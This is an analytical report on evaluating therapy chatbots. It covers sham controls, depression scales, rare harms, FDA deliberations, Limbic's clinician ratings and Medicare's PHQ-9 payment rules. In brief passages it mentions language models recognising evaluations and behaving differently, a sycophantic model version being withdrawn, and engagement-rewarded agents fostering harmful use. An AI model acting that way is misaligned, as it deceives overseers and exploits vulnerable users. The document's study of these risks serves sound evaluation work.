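A sham control is hard to design for a chatbot because nobody has settled what the therapeutic element is. If being listened to is part of the treatment, a sympathetic sham removes some of the effect the trial is meant to measure. If the sham is cold or silly, patients will guess which group they are in. Scott asked the committee what an ideal sham would be, and the transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) records several suggestions.

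| Comparison | Suggested by | What an advantage over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that talks about the weather | John Torous, psychiatrist | A benefit beyond having a conversation |
| A chatbot that offers relaxation exercises and support | Wayne Goodman, psychiatrist | A benefit from the particular therapy |
| A basic app with wellness advice | Ray Dorsey, neurologist | A benefit from adding the chatbot |
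| Walking, talking with other people, or medication | Ami Bhatt, cardiologist and chair, in her summary | How the device compares with other help |

Dorsey was the most blunt about waitlists, saying they would overstate the benefit. In its published record, the agency put this more mildly, writing that the committee felt waitlists "may not be ideal". None of the suggested controls would suit every purpose. A developer who wants to know whether its therapy techniques matter needs a comparison with Goodman's chatbot, while a doctor deciding what to recommend may care more about a comparison with walking or medication.

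Torous also wanted longer follow-up, complaining that much digital research shows only that people who used something for two days felt better on the third. The committee set no minimum period for the prescription device, but Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of people for sales without a prescription.

Jessica Jackson, a psychologist at the charity Mental Health America, said that companies tend to exclude difficult patients from these trials so that they can meet their endpoint, and that those patients then use the product once it is on sale. The Ash and Therabot studies both excluded people with psychosis and people at high risk of suicide. Those exclusions were reasonable precautions, but they mean the studies provide little evidence about how the agents would affect such people.

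### Endpoints and the clinician's interview

An endpoint is the outcome that decides whether a trial has succeeded. Jackson wanted some evidence "that is not the PHQ-9", because its total score can't show whether the symptoms come from depression or another disorder. Torous preferred measures of what people can do in daily life. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist at Cedars-Sinai, wanted trials to track side effects as drug trials do.

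Nobody proposed abandoning the questionnaire. Bhatt hoped for better measures in time but concluded that researchers had to use the existing ones. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the approved minutes, records support for endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning and how often a device misses safety problems.

One alternative is a clinician-rated scale, in which a trained interviewer scores severity. A common one for depression is the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). The interviewer rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6, for a total between 0 and 60, where higher is worse. Nine ratings depend mainly on what the patient says about topics such as sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts, and the other covers how sad the patient looks and sounds.

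A patient who has slept badly nearly every day because of a new baby gets 3 points for it on the PHQ-9. An interviewer can ask what keeps the patient awake and judge how much of the sleep loss reflects depression. The interviewer can also notice when someone who reports feeling fine speaks slowly and looks miserable.

The FDA accepted this kind of evidence in 2024 when it cleared Rejoyn, an app that provides six weeks of memory exercises and short therapy lessons for adults already taking an antidepressant. The main trial compared Rejoyn with a sham app, and its main outcome was the score on the MADRS, a 60-point depression scale. Scores fell by about two points more with Rejoyn. That difference is small, but comparing the app with a sham makes the result more convincing than comparing it with a waitlist would.

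Interviews cost far more than questionnaires, and patients can overstate their improvement in either. But a support agent trained on PHQ-9 scores would need a separate final test like the MADRS interview.

### Which outcome supports which claim

The argument about the "right" outcome is partly an argument about what the developer wants to claim.

| Outcome | Claim it can support | Who gives it weight | Main weakness |
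|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Users report fewer symptoms | Medicare, most chatbot researchers | Users know what they were given |
| Clinician-rated scale | Depression has become less severe | The FDA, in clearing Rejoyn | Expensive, and still relies on the patient's account |
| Remission | Few symptoms remain | Clinicians, as a goal of treatment | Ignores large gains that stop short of the cut-off |
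| Daily functioning | Users cope better with ordinary life | Torous, Jackson and several public speakers | Money, work and physical illness affect it too |
| Working alliance | Users can work with the agent | Therapy researchers | Not a health outcome |
| Satisfaction | Users find the agent acceptable | Developers | Often similar for better and worse treatments |
| Engagement | People keep using the agent | Insurers, alongside health outcomes | Can be a sign of dependence |

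Remission usually means a PHQ-9 score below 5 or a similarly low score on another scale. It is easier to understand than an effect size, and a patient who reaches it is less likely to have problems that the result hides. But like the NHS recovery rate, it depends on a cut-off, so it is better as a secondary result alongside the average change than as the only result.

The argument for measuring daily functioning is that most people want treatment in order to function better. Torous pointed out that the American diagnostic manual requires a problem to affect a person's life before it counts as a mental illness. He thought phones and wearable sensors could soon measure whether someone was doing more of what matters to them, which would be "a far superior outcome than the PHQ-9". Dorsey suggested measuring daily steps.

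Step counts don't require anyone to fill in a form, but they are a rough measure of depression. An agent could raise them by reminding people to walk. In chronic pain, improvements in step counts agreed poorly with improvements in pain. The Ash study measured functioning more broadly, tracking users' activity and social support as well as their symptoms, but it had no control group.

Some participants at the meeting defended the alliance. Anthony Becker, a US Navy psychiatrist, noted that language models match or beat people on ratings of empathy and alliance, and argued that the lack of a human connection was therefore not a clear barrier to using them. Jacobson, who led the Therabot work with Heinz, said that a therapeutic tool should be expected to form a bond with its users but should direct it towards treatment instead of companionship, a difference that an alliance score does not measure.

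Engagement drew the most suspicion. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, said that insurers want lasting use because most digital tools lose their users quickly, but he warned that generative AI may promote use with no clinical value. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist on the committee, expected too little use to have no effect, a moderate amount to help and a great deal to do harm. No study at the meeting had measured this pattern. If she is right, an agent rewarded for use would at first improve its users' health, but its reward would keep rising as further use harmed them.

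Engagement has one uncontroversial role in a trial, which is to help show whether the sham is a good match for the real agent. The FDA's background paper lists similar time and frequency of use among the features of a good sham. If users of the real agent spend six hours with it and users of the sham spend one, the trial partly compares different amounts of attention.

### Harms that the scales don't ask about

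An agent can lower PHQ-9 scores and still harm people. Suppose the invented client, whose first form totalled 14, is becoming manic four weeks later. She feels wonderful, hardly sleeps but doesn't feel tired, and has started spending her savings. She might score 1 for sleep, 1 for concentration, 2 for restlessness and 0 for everything else. By every rule in common use, her drop from 14 to 4 would be a large improvement.

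The GAD-7 wouldn't reliably catch this either. Neither form has questions about delusions, relying on the agent, or losing touch with friends, so EmoAgent had to add a separate delusions scale to its simulated tests.

Liran said that most studies he had seen were not even looking for problems such as psychosis linked to AI use, isolation and poorer relationships with other people. Becker described patients whose attachment to an AI had undermined their plans to see more people. Jackson worried that a detector built for the most acute emergencies might overlook self-injury without suicidal intent.

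These harms may be rare, so small trials will miss them. If a harm affects each user independently with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ users experiences it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a trial with no cases leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A trial with 106 users, the size of Therabot's treatment group, could not rule out a psychosis rate of 2.8% even if it found no cases. With 3,000 users the limit would be 0.1%, which is still 1,000 people if a million use the product. These figures support Dorsey's demand for thousands of users over several years, though it goes far beyond existing trials.

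Researchers can look for dangerous replies earlier with simulated users. Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT urged the FDA to require an interface through which outsiders could test an agent, including in staged crises. Such tests can cover situations that would arise only a few times in a trial. William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the committee that in their research they had found particularly unsafe replies to prompts about delusions and suicide.

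A simulated crisis tests what an agent writes but doesn't measure how its replies affect a real person. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist on the committee, added that language models can in some sense recognize an evaluation and may behave differently in one. She wanted such tests to complement clinical evidence, not replace it, which seems right. A bad reply in a simulation is good reason to stop and fix the agent, but an absence of bad replies is weaker evidence that the agent is safe, especially if the developer wrote the scenarios.

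### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not issued rules on these devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is not even draft guidance. The law firm Covington estimates in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take several months or years.

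Under the paper's proposal, risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how serious a mistake would be. Covington sees no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, but it also finds no explanation of how much evidence each level of risk would need. The maker of a depression chatbot therefore still can't look up whether its evidence must include MADRS interviews, a comparison with a sham chatbot or a year of follow-up.

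The paper also discusses evaluating AI somewhat the way medicine evaluates doctors. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, this would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation of the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, had similarly proposed collecting some endpoints later, from perhaps 10% of patients each year, because he feared that the growing list would stop any product from being approved. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen took the opposite view at the hearing, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and examines the problems later.

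Monitoring is necessary in any case because the product changes. Dorsey contrasted it with fluoxetine, an antidepressant that stays the same after its trial ends. Liran recalled that OpenAI once had to withdraw a version of its model because it was so sycophantic. A therapy app that automatically used the latest version would have exposed its patients to that sycophancy, whatever its original trial had shown.

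The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies offer devices to Medicare patients without prior authorization while they collect data. One of the first is Limbic, a London company whose Unpacked service delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. An AI voice conducts the sessions and a supervising clinician can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. This arrangement is close to the staged approach that Dorsey wanted, with human oversight first, but Limbic's selection does not mean the FDA has found that the treatment works.

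### Clinicians' ratings of an agent's skill

The best public evidence for Limbic's system does not measure patients' symptoms. It comes from a *Nature Medicine* study described in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. In the study, 227 volunteers with concerns such as worry or low mood each had one typed-up therapy session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system.

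A panel of 22 clinicians scored the anonymous transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge human therapists. Limbic's system averaged 4.5, higher than the plain models (3.2) and the therapists. Because the transcripts were anonymous, this is good evidence that the clinicians liked how Limbic's system conducted a session. But as Innolitics points out, the scale doesn't measure whether patients improve, and the transcripts came from single sessions with volunteers rather than courses of treatment.

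The company also tested the programs that check the conversation, and the results show why Jackson asked for false-negative rates. The program that looks for suicidal thoughts or danger to others had an F1 score of 0.69. This combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the program catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.54 misses 5% of people at risk. A program with the two numbers reversed misses 46%, but both have an F1 of 0.69. A regulator needs to tell these programs apart, so it needs to see recall and precision separately.

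Another component estimates whether a reply will improve symptoms by more or less than average, a prediction that a developer would want as a reward. Its F1 was 0.61. If half of the replies in the test were above average, a program that called every reply above average would have an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Researchers sometimes average F1 over both classes, and Limbic's result would compare better if it was calculated that way. Even so, an F1 of 0.61 is little reason to train an agent on such predictions.

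Disagreement among experts also weakens expert ratings. At the FDA meeting, Rariy and Ho were open to diagnosing depression partly from a person's voice, citing a company that reported strong agreement with clinicians. Goodman replied that he knew of no biomarkers for depression.

Averaging helps when clinicians disagree about transcripts. If two clinicians' scores typically have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ clinicians is:

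$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If any two clinicians' scores had a correlation of 0.3, for example, one clinician's score would have a reliability of 0.3, an average of three would have 0.56 and an average of ten would have 0.81. A large panel can therefore compare two agents fairly well even if its members often disagree. But training needs a judgement on each reply, and few developers can pay ten clinicians to read every one.

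Limbic checked a language model's scores against the clinicians' scores, then used the model to apply the scale to 19,674 real conversations. Using a model makes monitoring affordable, but its single score hides disagreement among clinicians, so a reply that half of them thought dangerous could appear average. For safety, the developer should keep each clinician's scores and examine the replies they disagreed on.

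### The argument over one standard questionnaire

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, was preparing to pay for results on the PHQ-9 while the FDA's advisers were asking for more than that questionnaire. CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) describes the terms of ACCESS, the payment scheme that Unpacked's patients belong to. A provider can receive up to $180 for a patient's first year of care for depression or anxiety. Medicare holds back half of its share until the year ends, and payment of that half depends partly on outcomes.

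Treatment counts as successful for a patient who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more if the score falls by at least 5 points. For a patient who starts below 10, it counts as successful if the final score is also below 10. The GAD-7 rule is the same, except that the required fall is 4 points. On the PHQ-9, a fall from 22 to 17 is therefore a success, but a fall from 10 to 6 is not. A patient who starts at 9 and stays at 9 is also counted as a success.

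The rule counts large improvements in severely ill patients, which a recovery rate would miss. But it has no control group, so a provider will be paid for some patients who would have improved without treatment. About a third of the waitlist group in Therabot's trial probably improved by 5 points within a month. Limbic is collecting its data for the FDA from patients in the same scheme, so their PHQ-9 scores will be both a payment target and evidence. This carries the risks that targets brought in England's therapy services.

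In *Prescribing Measures* (2021), Praveetha Patalay and Eiko Fried objected to large research funders' decision to require a few common questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. They warned that a mandate can make a convenient scale look like a gold standard and discourage work on better ones. Depression scales cover different symptoms, so the choice of scale can change a result. In the ChatMind trial, for example, the app did better than no chatbot on the PHQ-9 but not clearly better on a second depression scale. If every study used only the PHQ-9, nobody would see such discrepancies, and every study would miss whatever the PHQ-9 misses.

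The argument for a common measure is that results are hard to compare without one. Ash, Therabot and ChatMind all reported PHQ-9 scores, so readers can at least compare their score changes in the same units. Therabot's anxiety results can't be compared this way because they came from a less common questionnaire. Short questionnaires also get more answers than long ones, and small companies can afford them. Even Jackson, who had asked for more than the PHQ-9, reminded the committee that many developers have few resources.

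This is a good argument for including the PHQ-9 in every trial, but not for using it alone. ACCESS goes a little further by requiring providers to ask each patient at the end whether they feel better, worse or the same. Medicare plans to use the answers to check whether its 5-point and 4-point thresholds match what patients notice. Providers can also report the WHODAS 2.0, a World Health Organization questionnaire on daily functioning. This is optional until the end of 2027, so the providers whose patients function worst have the least reason to report it.
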